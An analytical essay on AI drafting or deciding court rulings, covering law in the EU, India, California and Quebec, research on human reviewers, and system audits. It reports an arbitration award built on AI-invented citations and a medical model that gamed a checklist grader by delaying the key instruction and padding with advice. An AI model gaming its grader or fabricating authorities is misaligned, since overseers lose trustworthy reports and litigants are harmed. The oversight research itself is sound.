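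Most of the high-risk duties for AI software were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including courts, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already in use on that date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If courts count as public authorities, a court that installs a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

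### Can software be a "tribunal established by law"?

The fair-trial argument predates these rules and does not depend on how AI is defined. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the United Kingdom, entitles everyone to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in cases that decide their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. It does not say that the tribunal must be human, which its drafters had no reason to specify in 1950.

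The European Court of Human Rights has often defined a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence on the basis of legal rules, after a prescribed procedure. The Court of Justice uses a similar test for EU law, and the European Commission's draft guidelines quote it. The court considers whether a body is established by law, permanent and independent, whether its jurisdiction is compulsory, whether both sides take part, and whether it applies rules of law. None of these definitions mentions a person, so someone defending a software tribunal would start from them.

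The best authority on the other side is *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland*, decided by the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights in 2020. Iceland's justice minister had departed from an expert committee's ranking when choosing judges for a new appeal court. In finding a violation, the court held that the notion of a tribunal implies judges chosen on merit, who have both technical competence and moral integrity. Software can hardly have moral integrity, even if it might show technical competence. However, the case was not about machines, so the passage supports a right to a human judge but does not establish one.

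Independence may be the more practical difficulty. Courts usually assess it by looking at how judges are appointed, paid and removed. The judgment from which the Commission takes its checklist arose from a pay cut for Portuguese judges. Software has no salary, so the concern is instead who can change its rules. In Germany, a justice ministry coordinates the order-for-payment procedure, and public authorities are among the creditors who use it. If a ministry could alter how a program decides contested claims, the executive would be deciding in advance cases to which the state may be a party. A statute authorising the software would help to make it "established by law" but would not make it independent.

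Even if software can't be a tribunal, it might lawfully make the first ruling. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the Strasbourg court accepted that administrative authorities may punish minor traffic offences, as long as the person can challenge the decision before a tribunal that offers all the guarantees of Article 6. A state could argue that an order for payment works the same way, since the software acts in place of the authority and anyone who objects can go to a judge. But in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the court held that an ordinary criminal court must meet Article 6's requirements at first instance, even if its decisions can be appealed.

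So the state's argument is stronger for some procedures than for others. An order for payment leaves disputed claims to an ordinary trial. But if software decided whether the customer had paid 300 euros in cash, it would be conducting the trial itself, and *De Cubber* would be a strong argument against allowing this.

People can also waive some of their rights under Article 6, but they must do so unequivocally. A state could more easily argue that a British passenger waived these rights by accepting an automatic conviction than that a German debtor did so by staying silent.

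No judgment of the European Court of Human Rights appears to have dealt with a ruling made by software. Deputat expects civil cases to adapt to AI more easily than criminal ones, because the parties have more control over the proceedings. That seems right where the parties consent, but the argument is weaker for a defendant who faces a company with thousands of claims and has no say over the procedure.

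### India's draft and California's statute

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), released as a draft for public comment on 3 June 2026, would require a person to decide every case. The draft prohibits any judgment, order or finding made "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". It also prohibits AI systems from adjudicating or sentencing without a human in the loop, which it defines as human review and verification, with a person making the final decision. No authority could relax these prohibitions. The draft would also ban AI that scores people's risk of reoffending or assesses the credibility of witnesses.

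One of the draft regulations creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of the technology, and another is headed "Innovation over Restraint". The AI secretariat attached to each court's AI committee could certify that an administrative tool, such as one that schedules hearings, is reliable, and nobody would then have to verify its individual outputs. India would thus accept system-level oversight for court administration but require individual review for deciding cases.

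The draft's ban is less firm than it looks. The officer responsible for an AI output may skip verifying it if they record their reasons in writing, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes verification mandatory. It is also unclear whether the draft would forbid something like the German procedure, because its definition of algorithmic decision-making is broad enough to include fixed rules, but the regulations as a whole apply to AI, meaning systems that infer and learn.

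The Supreme Court extended the time for comments on the regulations, and in mid-September Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* still described them as a draft. In a judgment of 2 July 2026, the court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent", and held that AI may be used only "in aid of adjudication".

California's rule is already law, but it concerns arbitrators. Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. For courts, the statute only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit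 its existing standard on generative AI.

An earlier version of the bill also barred AI from replacing the arbitrator's "independent analysis of the facts, the law, and the evidence". Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the bill would make the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator "virtually unusable". The final statute omits the sentence on independent analysis but keeps the strict words "any part". When software weighs the evidence and drafts an award that a human arbitrator then revises, the arbitrator has arguably delegated part of the process.

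Federal law may limit the statute. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton warned that a state's categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which protects arbitration agreements from state interference. In the same article, another law professor, Amy Schmitz, doubted that courts would enforce an award under that Act if no human had signed off on it. *LaPaglia v. Valve* might have clarified matters. The claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025.

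### The award with invented authorities

A Quebec court addressed the question of delegation in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360). This appears to be the first case in which a state court set aside an award drafted by AI, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

The dispute was over retroactive payments. Osman, a company that housed and supported adults for the public health service, asked for them in 2021 and was refused. Nearly three years later its association, ARIHQ, gave formal notice of a claim for about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. ARIHQ's agreement with the health ministry set a 90-day limit for such notices. In August 2025 the arbitrator upheld the limit and dismissed the claim without considering whether Osman was owed anything.

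Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They first argued that a contract could not shorten the civil code's three-year limit for bringing a claim. The court rejected this argument because a judge hearing an application for annulment may not correct an arbitrator's errors of law. Their second argument was that the arbitrator had let AI make the decision.

The evidence was in the footnotes, and the judge goes through the references one by one in extracts that Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, has published in translation. Nobody could find an article that the arbitrator attributed to a legal scholar. Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. A fifth reference, to an arbitration award that supposedly upheld a 30-day limit in a contract, was also false. The nearest real decision concerned an employee who had missed a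 30-day limit set by statute. These five were the only authorities in the award, apart from references that the arbitrator repeated when summarising the parties' arguments.

Santé Québec objected that nobody had called an expert to prove the use of AI. The judge replied that proof on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard, was enough. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role in reviewing the result". The court annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

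The judge reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, relying on an old maxim, "he who decides must hear". The judge accepted that lawyers use language models to summarise documents, search large files, transcribe recordings, improve a draft and do legal research, and saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool. The arbitrator went wrong by leaving the legal reasoning to the tool and not checking what it produced.

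The court also declined to impose a general prohibition. A decision that cites false references, or that someone drafted with AI, need not be void if the use was minimal or concerned a minor point. The judge added that the result might differ on an ordinary appeal or judicial review, where a decision could stand despite the defect if it was free of error or reasonable, but did not decide the question. A litigant who appeals against a judge's AI-written ruling might therefore lose because the ruling happened to be correct, even if nobody had really considered the case.

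The arbitrator presumably signed the award, so it would not count as fully autonomous. The court still asked whether the arbitrator had done the work. It could do so only because the software had made mistakes that anyone could check. If the software had cited five genuine decisions, the arbitrator could have delegated just as much and left no evidence of it. This kind of proof will become rarer as models invent fewer references.

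A ruling based on the parties' choice of arbitrator may also apply only partly to courts, since litigants don't choose their judge. The Quebec court did, however, cite Canadian Judicial Council guidance that no judge may delegate decisions to an assistant or "a computer program", whatever its capabilities. In arbitration, the argument from choice can even support the use of AI. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties could agree to let AI make the whole decision, and that a court would then have few grounds for annulling the award.

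### Where the law insists on a person

India's draft, California's statute, the Canadian guidance and the judgment in *ARIHQ* all require the judge or arbitrator to decide each case personally rather than delegate the task. Such a rule has little effect if the legislature never gave the task to a person. Under the British statute on automatic convictions, no magistrate has a decision to delegate. In Germany, parliament permitted the machine processing. A judge who quietly lets software write rulings is therefore in a much weaker legal position than a parliament that openly sets up a procedure without judges, although the litigant may see no difference.

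The GDPR and the AI Act, by contrast, accept safeguards around the system, but they differ in who has to act. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the authorising statute can rely largely on the affected person to object or ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people on the court's side must be able to monitor the system and reverse its outputs, which is closer to system-level oversight. But Article 14 does not yet apply to courts, and it probably won't cover the German software when it does.

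In Europe, a national statute that allows rulings no person has reviewed could still breach Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Until the European Court of Human Rights hears such a case, a state's legal position is strongest where the claim is undisputed and a judge is available on request, and weakest where software would have to decide which party is telling the truth.

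## How much does a human reviewer of each ruling add?

In Los Angeles, people review a kind of claim that Germany leaves to software. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the county's Superior Court, and when they don't, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. California law requires debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect them, to support such a request with evidence. Each year court staff check as many as 30,000 requests before a judge decides. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that a court attorney spends four minutes on a case. In that time the attorney has to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file of about 55 pages.

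The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect such as an expired time limit should have ruled out any judgment. In 10%, the creditor should have received less, and in 32% it should have had to correct its papers first. About half of the cases came from a random sample of 92 requests, which shows how often the court refused requests. The court had not rejected any of the 92 for failing the requirements in the audit, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

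Removing the reviewers would therefore have made little difference to the defendants in those 92 cases, at least on these requirements. Review may still have helped in a way the audit could not detect, because debt buyers may prepare their papers more carefully when they expect an attorney to read them.

The attorneys probably lacked time more than ability. Worledge and colleagues also gave law students 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Without AI help, the students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, which is 73% of a small sample. They also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect.

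### Two ways for a reviewer to fail

A person who reviews software's output can accept a wrong result or overrule a right one. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes reviewers' accuracy by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A court that knew both rates and how often its software was wrong could calculate how much its reviewers add.

Suppose the software gets 50 out of 1,000 orders wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 25 orders. If the same reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct orders, that adds 19 errors, so the court issues 44 wrong orders instead of 50. Now suppose the software improves and gets only 10 orders wrong. The reviewer, working at the same rates, corrects 5 errors and adds about 20, so the court issues about 25 wrong orders instead of 10.

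More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, which is harder when the software is more accurate. But the formula counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who introduces errors of a few euros into twenty orders may still be worth having if they stop one order against the wrong person.

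### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches. A judge who receives a draft checks it for mistakes instead of working out an answer from the file. In the plumber's case, the judge would find the names, the invoice and the cited statute correct, and nothing would lead the judge to the receipt that the draft leaves out.

Williams calls this an error of omission and argues that a reviewer can find one only by redoing the work the software was meant to save. An error of commission, such as the invented authorities in the Quebec arbitration award, appears in the text, where anyone can check it.

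Experience then makes the judge less careful. After two hundred correct drafts, the judge has spent hours checking files without changing anything, and so opens fewer of them. A wrong draft looks like the correct ones, and people who monitor reliable machines tend to get worse at noticing rare failures.

Anchoring is a separate effect, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, whether or not they trust its source. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) describes three experiments in which experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after learning of a sentencing demand. Their sentences moved towards the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, and even when they had thrown dice to produce it themselves. Expertise did not reduce the effect. The paper's explanation is that seeing a number makes people think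 of arguments that fit it. A judge who has seen "900 euros" may think more readily of reasons to doubt a cash receipt.

Warning judges that the software is unreliable might weaken automation bias but not anchoring. Judges could avoid most of both by choosing their own figure before seeing the software's, but then the draft would save them very little time.

### What judges did with risk scores

Most of the evidence about real judges comes from American criminal courts, where software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge sees the score and decides on bail. Most of the programs are simple statistical formulas. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* reproduces the one Kentucky introduced in March 2011, which gave points for each "yes" answer on a list of questions. A total of up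 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

Kentucky's judges responded to risk scores at first but less so over time, which suggests that automation bias can be resisted. In the months after the state made risk assessment mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) reported. But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared.

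Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and found the same resistance elsewhere. In the first randomised trial in the field, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without one. Several other studies found that judges often overrode the software, and in Virginia its influence on sentences declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

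Judges who override an algorithm's advice do not necessarily improve on it, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examined bail decisions in which judges had done so. In these decisions, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The usual case for a human reviewer is that a person can consider information the software lacks, and a minority of judges seem to do this successfully. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges in this research were less likely to release people whose violent charges or aggravating circumstances suggested danger. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample was only 62 judges.

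Whether judges follow the advice also depends on how it affects them personally. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from some of the blame if a released defendant goes on to offend.

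Elections have a similar effect. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, concludes that the judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

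An agreement rate of 70% is weak evidence about the quality of review, because it could come from judges who weigh the advice, judges who would have decided the same way without it, or judges who use it when it suits them.

These studies may also understate how much judges would rely on a draft ruling. A risk score covers only one question, and the judge still has to make the decision. Ignoring the score therefore adds no work, while rejecting a draft means the judge has to write the ruling.

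### Judges and students with language models

The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, roughly half the country's total, into three groups: 1,197 received the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

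Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers also had a language model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment, and it rated the later ones slightly better. The pooled judgments of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

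These results are encouraging about speed, but they don't show how often judges caught the assistant's mistakes, because nobody had established the right answer in each case. A stable appeal rate is weak evidence, since a party who doesn't notice an error won't appeal.

The chat records show more directly how the judges worked. *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) classes about a fifth of the prompts as "substantial AI delegation", in which judges asked what the best decision would be or had the assistant write legal reasoning with little input of their own. Training reduced this share. Mehmood and colleagues found that it also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more effort to check, and towards tasks such as improving a text.

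The Los Angeles researchers came closer to measuring what a reviewer adds. They built an assistant on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since superseded. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended whether to find it met and quoted the passage in the file that it relied on. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of their 66 law students access to it. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest and about a quarter faster.

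The assisted students' advantage over the assistant working alone was much smaller. They scored one to three points higher on six of the seven requirements and two points lower on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted a few that unassisted students did not make.

A four-hour session is too short to test whether reviewers grow careless after months of correct drafts, and a student loses nothing by rejecting a draft. Court staff would have more experience than students and more reasons to agree with the software.

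Few judges so far have reviewed AI drafts in their own work. In a survey of American federal judges covered by LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 1.8% said they had used AI to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions. Williams reports 112 respondents, so that is about two judges. Yet federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* attributes these failures to automation bias and notes that litigants pointed out the errors. Two episodes are too few to give a failure rate, but these were errors of commission, false statements in the text that a reviewer can find by checking them.

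### Is assisting a judge safer than replacing one?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government software and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Second, the policies are written as if people could, which creates a false sense of security and lets governments adopt flawed software without having to fix it.

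The research on judges only partly supports the first point, because judges often refused to follow risk scores and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The second point holds even if reviewers are moderately good, because a court cannot know how much protection its reviewers give if it has never measured their performance. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* finds limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to see AI adopted.

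Green would replace the blanket requirement with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify this in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved. A court would have to show, for example, how many faulty drafts its judges caught in a test, and could not just promise that a judge will sign every ruling. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies for courts, because judges may lack full control over the systems they use.

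If nobody knows how well the reviewers perform, software that assists a judge is not necessarily safer than software that replaces one. A legislature that openly hands a type of case to software has to pass a law and defend it, so it has good reason to demand software that is reliable enough to work alone. A court that buys a drafting assistant can accept a lower standard because it expects the judge to catch the errors. If the judge then signs whatever the draft proposes, the software is deciding cases that nobody would have trusted it to decide. The arrangement may also get worse over time, as judges who seldom write rulings from scratch lose the skills they need to find errors in a draft.

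The suggested remedy is to assign each task to either the judge or the software. Software could transcribe hearings, organise files and put a finished judgment into the court's format, while the judge establishes the facts and applies the law. Summaries are harder to assign, because choosing what to leave out is already partly a decision about what matters. If the judge and the software draft a ruling together, no one can separate their contributions afterwards. On this view, lawmakers should decide openly which of them should draft rulings, even if the answer is to keep the software out.

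This objection is persuasive against full drafts but goes too far as a general rule. In the Los Angeles experiment, students and software working together on the same questions did better than students alone. Errors about how much was owed when the original creditor wrote off the debt fell by 62%. Finding that amount means searching many pages, while checking a quoted passage takes seconds. Shared work seems to go well when a person can check an answer much faster than they could produce it. A judge checking a draft ruling on whether the customer paid in cash does not save that time, because they have to read the whole file to know what the draft left out.

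### What an imperfect reviewer can still do

A reviewer who misses subtle errors may still catch absurd ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners, whose job was to read carefully, found the wrong judicial panel, missing signatures and a provision that did not exist. They remarked that one of the judgments "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models make fewer such blunders, so a reviewer who can catch only blunders will find fewer errors.

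A party can also question the judge who signed a ruling, which is valuable if the judge formed a view of the case. A judge who signed the draft without reading it could only repeat its reasons or invent new ones.

A reviewer can also refuse to approve rulings. When the Dutch state courts stopped processing e-Court's requests, its automated awards were of little use to creditors, even though the judges had not retried any cases. Even a fairly inattentive reviewer has some power over the system, because nothing takes effect until that person acts. But the reviewer has to be willing to refuse, and a judge with a secure post can hold up a thousand orders more easily than a clerk whose manager counts how many are processed.

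Judges are therefore better placed than most reviewers in some ways and worse in others. *Judges-in-the-loop* assesses their professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that they cannot provide all the oversight needed. Judges have a duty to decide personally, and their training helps them recognise bad legal arguments. But it does not teach them to estimate how often a program is wrong, and they see only the cases assigned to them. They also face backlogs and, in some American states, elections. The article proposes a different way of involving judges in oversight, intended to protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

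### When review is only a signature

Individual review can add something only if the reviewer has information that might change the result. In the German order for payment, the file contains only the creditor's form. If a court officer spent four minutes on each of North Rhine-Westphalia's 1.8 million cases, the reviews would take about 120,000 hours a year, and no one would learn about the customer's 300 euros. The officer might spot a suspicious claim, but the preset limits are already meant to catch those. Where the parties do file evidence, as in Los Angeles, a reviewer might find something in it that changes the result.

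The reviewer then needs enough time to look for it. The gap between the court's record and the students' suggests that a checklist and a few more minutes can matter a great deal, although the students also knew they were in a study. For disputed facts, the judge should read what the parties have submitted before seeing the draft. Rejecting a draft should also take no more effort than approving it, because a tired judge will be inclined to approve if that takes one click and rejection takes an afternoon of writing.

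Without these conditions, a judge's review adds very little beyond a signature. The court may not notice this, because its records will show only that a judge approved nearly every draft. Those records would look the same whether the software was excellent or the judge had stopped reading.

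## What can a supervisor of the whole system detect and correct?

Suppose a court lets software decide 20,000 small claims a month, and nobody reads the files before the rulings take effect. The software gets 1% of them wrong, or 200 a month, including one in which it orders a plumber's customer to pay 900 euros instead of 600. A supervisor who is in charge of the system, but not of any single case, can set the rules, test the software, audit a sample of rulings, monitor the statistics, send doubtful cases to a judge and switch the system off.

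### Rules and tests before the first ruling

An error in a rule is cheap to find, because one rule governs many cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* shows the saving in a medical setting. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives readable rules from past decisions about whether to use donated kidneys, so that clinicians could check 113 rules instead of 21,574 organs. For each rule, the reviewer can let the software apply it, return those cases to people, or flag it for the opposite action because policy or research has changed. One rule reproduced a habit of rejecting kidneys that recent research suggests might be usable. Someone who compared single cases with past practice would have marked those rejections as correct. (In this first trial a language model did the reviewing, not clinicians.)

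A supervisor cannot tell from reading a rule whether the software will get the right facts to apply it to. "Deduct payments already made" is a good rule, but it doesn't help a customer whose receipt the software cannot read. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents whose owners set limits beforehand and inspect the logs afterwards. It lists four points at which this can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. By reading the rules, a supervisor can catch only a bad specification.

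The supervisor has to run the software on cases with known answers to see whether it follows the rules. Testers can include many examples of a rare case, such as 500 handwritten receipts when an ordinary week might bring five. They can also change only one fact in a file to see whether the ruling changes. They will miss problems they did not think of and problems caused by later changes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may do badly on claims about long COVID.

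Developers can also make a test less reliable by tuning their software to it. If they try many versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best, they are partly selecting for whatever the marker rewards. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns of this when one AI system marks another, because AI markers tend to favour longer answers, for example. It describes a study in which a medical model earned points for each item on a checklist. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Software that writes rulings might likewise score well for citing every relevant statute and still order the wrong sum. A court can reduce the problem by keeping some test cases from the developers.

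### What a sample of 300 can show

Once the system is running, the supervisor can draw 300 of the month's 20,000 rulings at random and have someone reread the files. At ten minutes per file, the limit in the Los Angeles experiment, this takes 50 hours, while rereading all of them would take more than 3,300.

Each ruling in the sample has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. On average, the sample contains three wrong rulings. The auditors will therefore probably discover that something is wrong, and they can try to correct those three, but about 197 other wrong rulings still stand. The customer's case has a 1.5% chance of being in the sample.

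A supervisor needs to check more files to find a rarer fault. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to checks on whether researchers understand work that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the items would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 1% would fail, the same chance requires about 460 audits.

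If the auditors find no errors in a sample of 300 rulings, the supervisor can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. A system with a 1% error rate would produce a clean sample one time in twenty. At a rate of 0.5%, a clean sample would occur 22% of the time, even though 100 people a month would be receiving wrong rulings. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the auditors would have to read about 3,000 files without finding an error.

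The average can also hide a fault that affects only a few people. Suppose all 200 wrong rulings fall within a group of 400 defendants who sent in handwritten receipts, so that half the group gets the wrong result. The sample will contain about six of these defendants, three of them with wrong rulings. Those three may also have the same creditor or live in the same town, and three cases are too few to show which of these factors matters. The supervisor correctly reports an error rate of 1% for the whole system, but the rate for defendants with handwritten receipts is 50%. A separate sample of 100 from that group would turn up about 50 errors, but someone has to suspect the group first. *Comprehension Audits* recommends picking some items by warning signs and some at random, and notes that the warning signs matter most when failures are rare.

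### The missing answer key

All of this assumes that an auditor knows a wrong ruling on sight. Often nobody has an answer key, and competent judges disagree.

Suppose two judges reading the same files would reach different results in 10% of cases. A judge auditing 300 rulings from software as good as a second judge would then disagree with about 30. If the software also made plain mistakes in 3% of cases, the auditor would disagree with about 38. But even without those mistakes, chance alone could put the count anywhere between roughly 20 and 40, so a count of 38 would not show that the software makes them. The auditor also could not tell which nine of the 38 were the plain mistakes. A larger sample would separate the two rates of disagreement only if the court knew precisely how often its judges normally disagree. To learn that, it would have to let several judges decide the same cases without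 seeing each other's answers.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) starts from research showing that disagreement between reviewers often reflects real ambiguity rather than error. It proposes asking whether a decision can be derived from the governing rules, instead of whether a second reviewer would have made the same one. An auditor would then accept either answer to an open question and object only to rulings that no reading of the rules supports. This test suits questions about time limits and interest rates, but it helps less with facts. An order to pay 900 euros follows from the rules if the customer paid nothing, so the auditor still has to look at the receipt to see whether the customer paid.

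Even where the rules seem clear, the answer key may be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compared an AI-built key for 60 rule-based cases with outcomes that readers had settled, and the two differed in 18. In the disagreements the researchers inspected, the key reflected one rule but omitted another clause, often in a newer regulation. For example, the key listed one application as approved because the application met a limit on electrical capacity, but the readers rejected it under a later rule on eligibility. A court using such a key would mark some correct rulings as errors. If its software missed the same clauses, the court would also mark errors as correct. Past judgments are a risky substitute for a key. The Los Angeles court had granted judgments that it should have denied, and software tested against them would be scored as correct for granting similar ones.

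### Fifteen years of random audits

The best evidence on random audits comes from a tribunal with human judges. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, hears disputes over benefits such as disability compensation. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys checked these drafts for legal errors and wrote to the judge about any they found, and the judge could correct the draft before it was issued.

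Because cases were selected for review at random, the reviewed cases could be compared with the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them using records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Reviewing a 5% sample should do little for the other 95%, but here even the cases in the sample fared no better.

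During this time the Board told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the reviewers counted errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, nearly three-quarters were sent back. That figure exaggerates the problem, since veterans presumably appeal the weakest decisions. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases does not have this flaw.

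Ho and colleagues attribute the failure to the programme's design. The reviewers were supposed to find errors, but each one they found lowered the accuracy rate by which others judged the Board. The companion study, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, concludes that the Board used the programme to placate Congress "with the appearance of accuracy". David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the review office, called the published rate "an essentially arbitrary number".

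The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, looked at the Board again some years later in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). It could not verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had no written procedure for calculating the rate and had lost data. The GAO also recommended studying whether the Board's judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board refused, arguing that judges should be independent and that each case has its own facts. That is a reasonable argument for leaving individual judges alone, but without such a study nobody knows how much disagreement between them is normal, which makes an audit hard to interpret. A court could not cite judicial independence to refuse a similar study of its software, because software has no such independence to protect.

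### Watching the totals and picking out doubtful cases

Statistics take less work than audits and cover every ruling. If 80% of claimants normally win the full amount, chance will rarely move that share by a percentage point in a month with 20,000 rulings. A faulty update that added 200 full awards might therefore be visible. But the share could also rise because a large creditor filed a batch of strong claims, and the supervisor would have to open files to find out which had happened.

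Overall figures do not shift if a fault has been present since the first day or if errors cancel each other out, and they barely change if the errors affect only a small group. Caputo proposes that agencies publish error rates for separate groups and decide in advance how large a change triggers a review. This helps only with groups that someone has thought to list. Baum and colleagues consider aggregate patterns too coarse for harms that become recognisable only when it is too late to prevent them.

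The supervisor can also have the software attach a confidence score to each ruling and send those with low scores to a judge. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives a method for deciding how many cases to send. The court sets the largest share of rulings it will tolerate being both wrong and unreviewed. The method uses the results of earlier reviews to keep the long-run share at or below that limit with as few reviews as possible, even if the cases change over time.

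This improves on a fixed sample because it limits the number of errors that stand instead of only estimating it. It assumes that reviewed cases are decided correctly, which the Los Angeles court's record gives reason to doubt. The limit also applies to the average error rate across all cases, so a tolerance of 1% permits 200 wrong rulings out of 20,000, and all of them could fall on people with handwritten receipts.

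Random audits remain necessary however good the sorting is, because the errors most likely to slip through are the confident ones. If the software never registered the customer's receipt, it had no basis for assigning a low confidence score. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore calls for random review of the cases that nobody flagged. It recommends this even where disagreement between two assessments triggers the review, because both may have made the same mistake.

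### One mistake repeated thousands of times

Judges make different errors in different cases, such as overlooking a receipt when tired or misunderstanding a rule about interest. A software fault, by contrast, recurs in every case that fits until someone finds and fixes it, and a creditor who notices it can exploit it in the meantime. But a single repair protects everyone whose case comes later.
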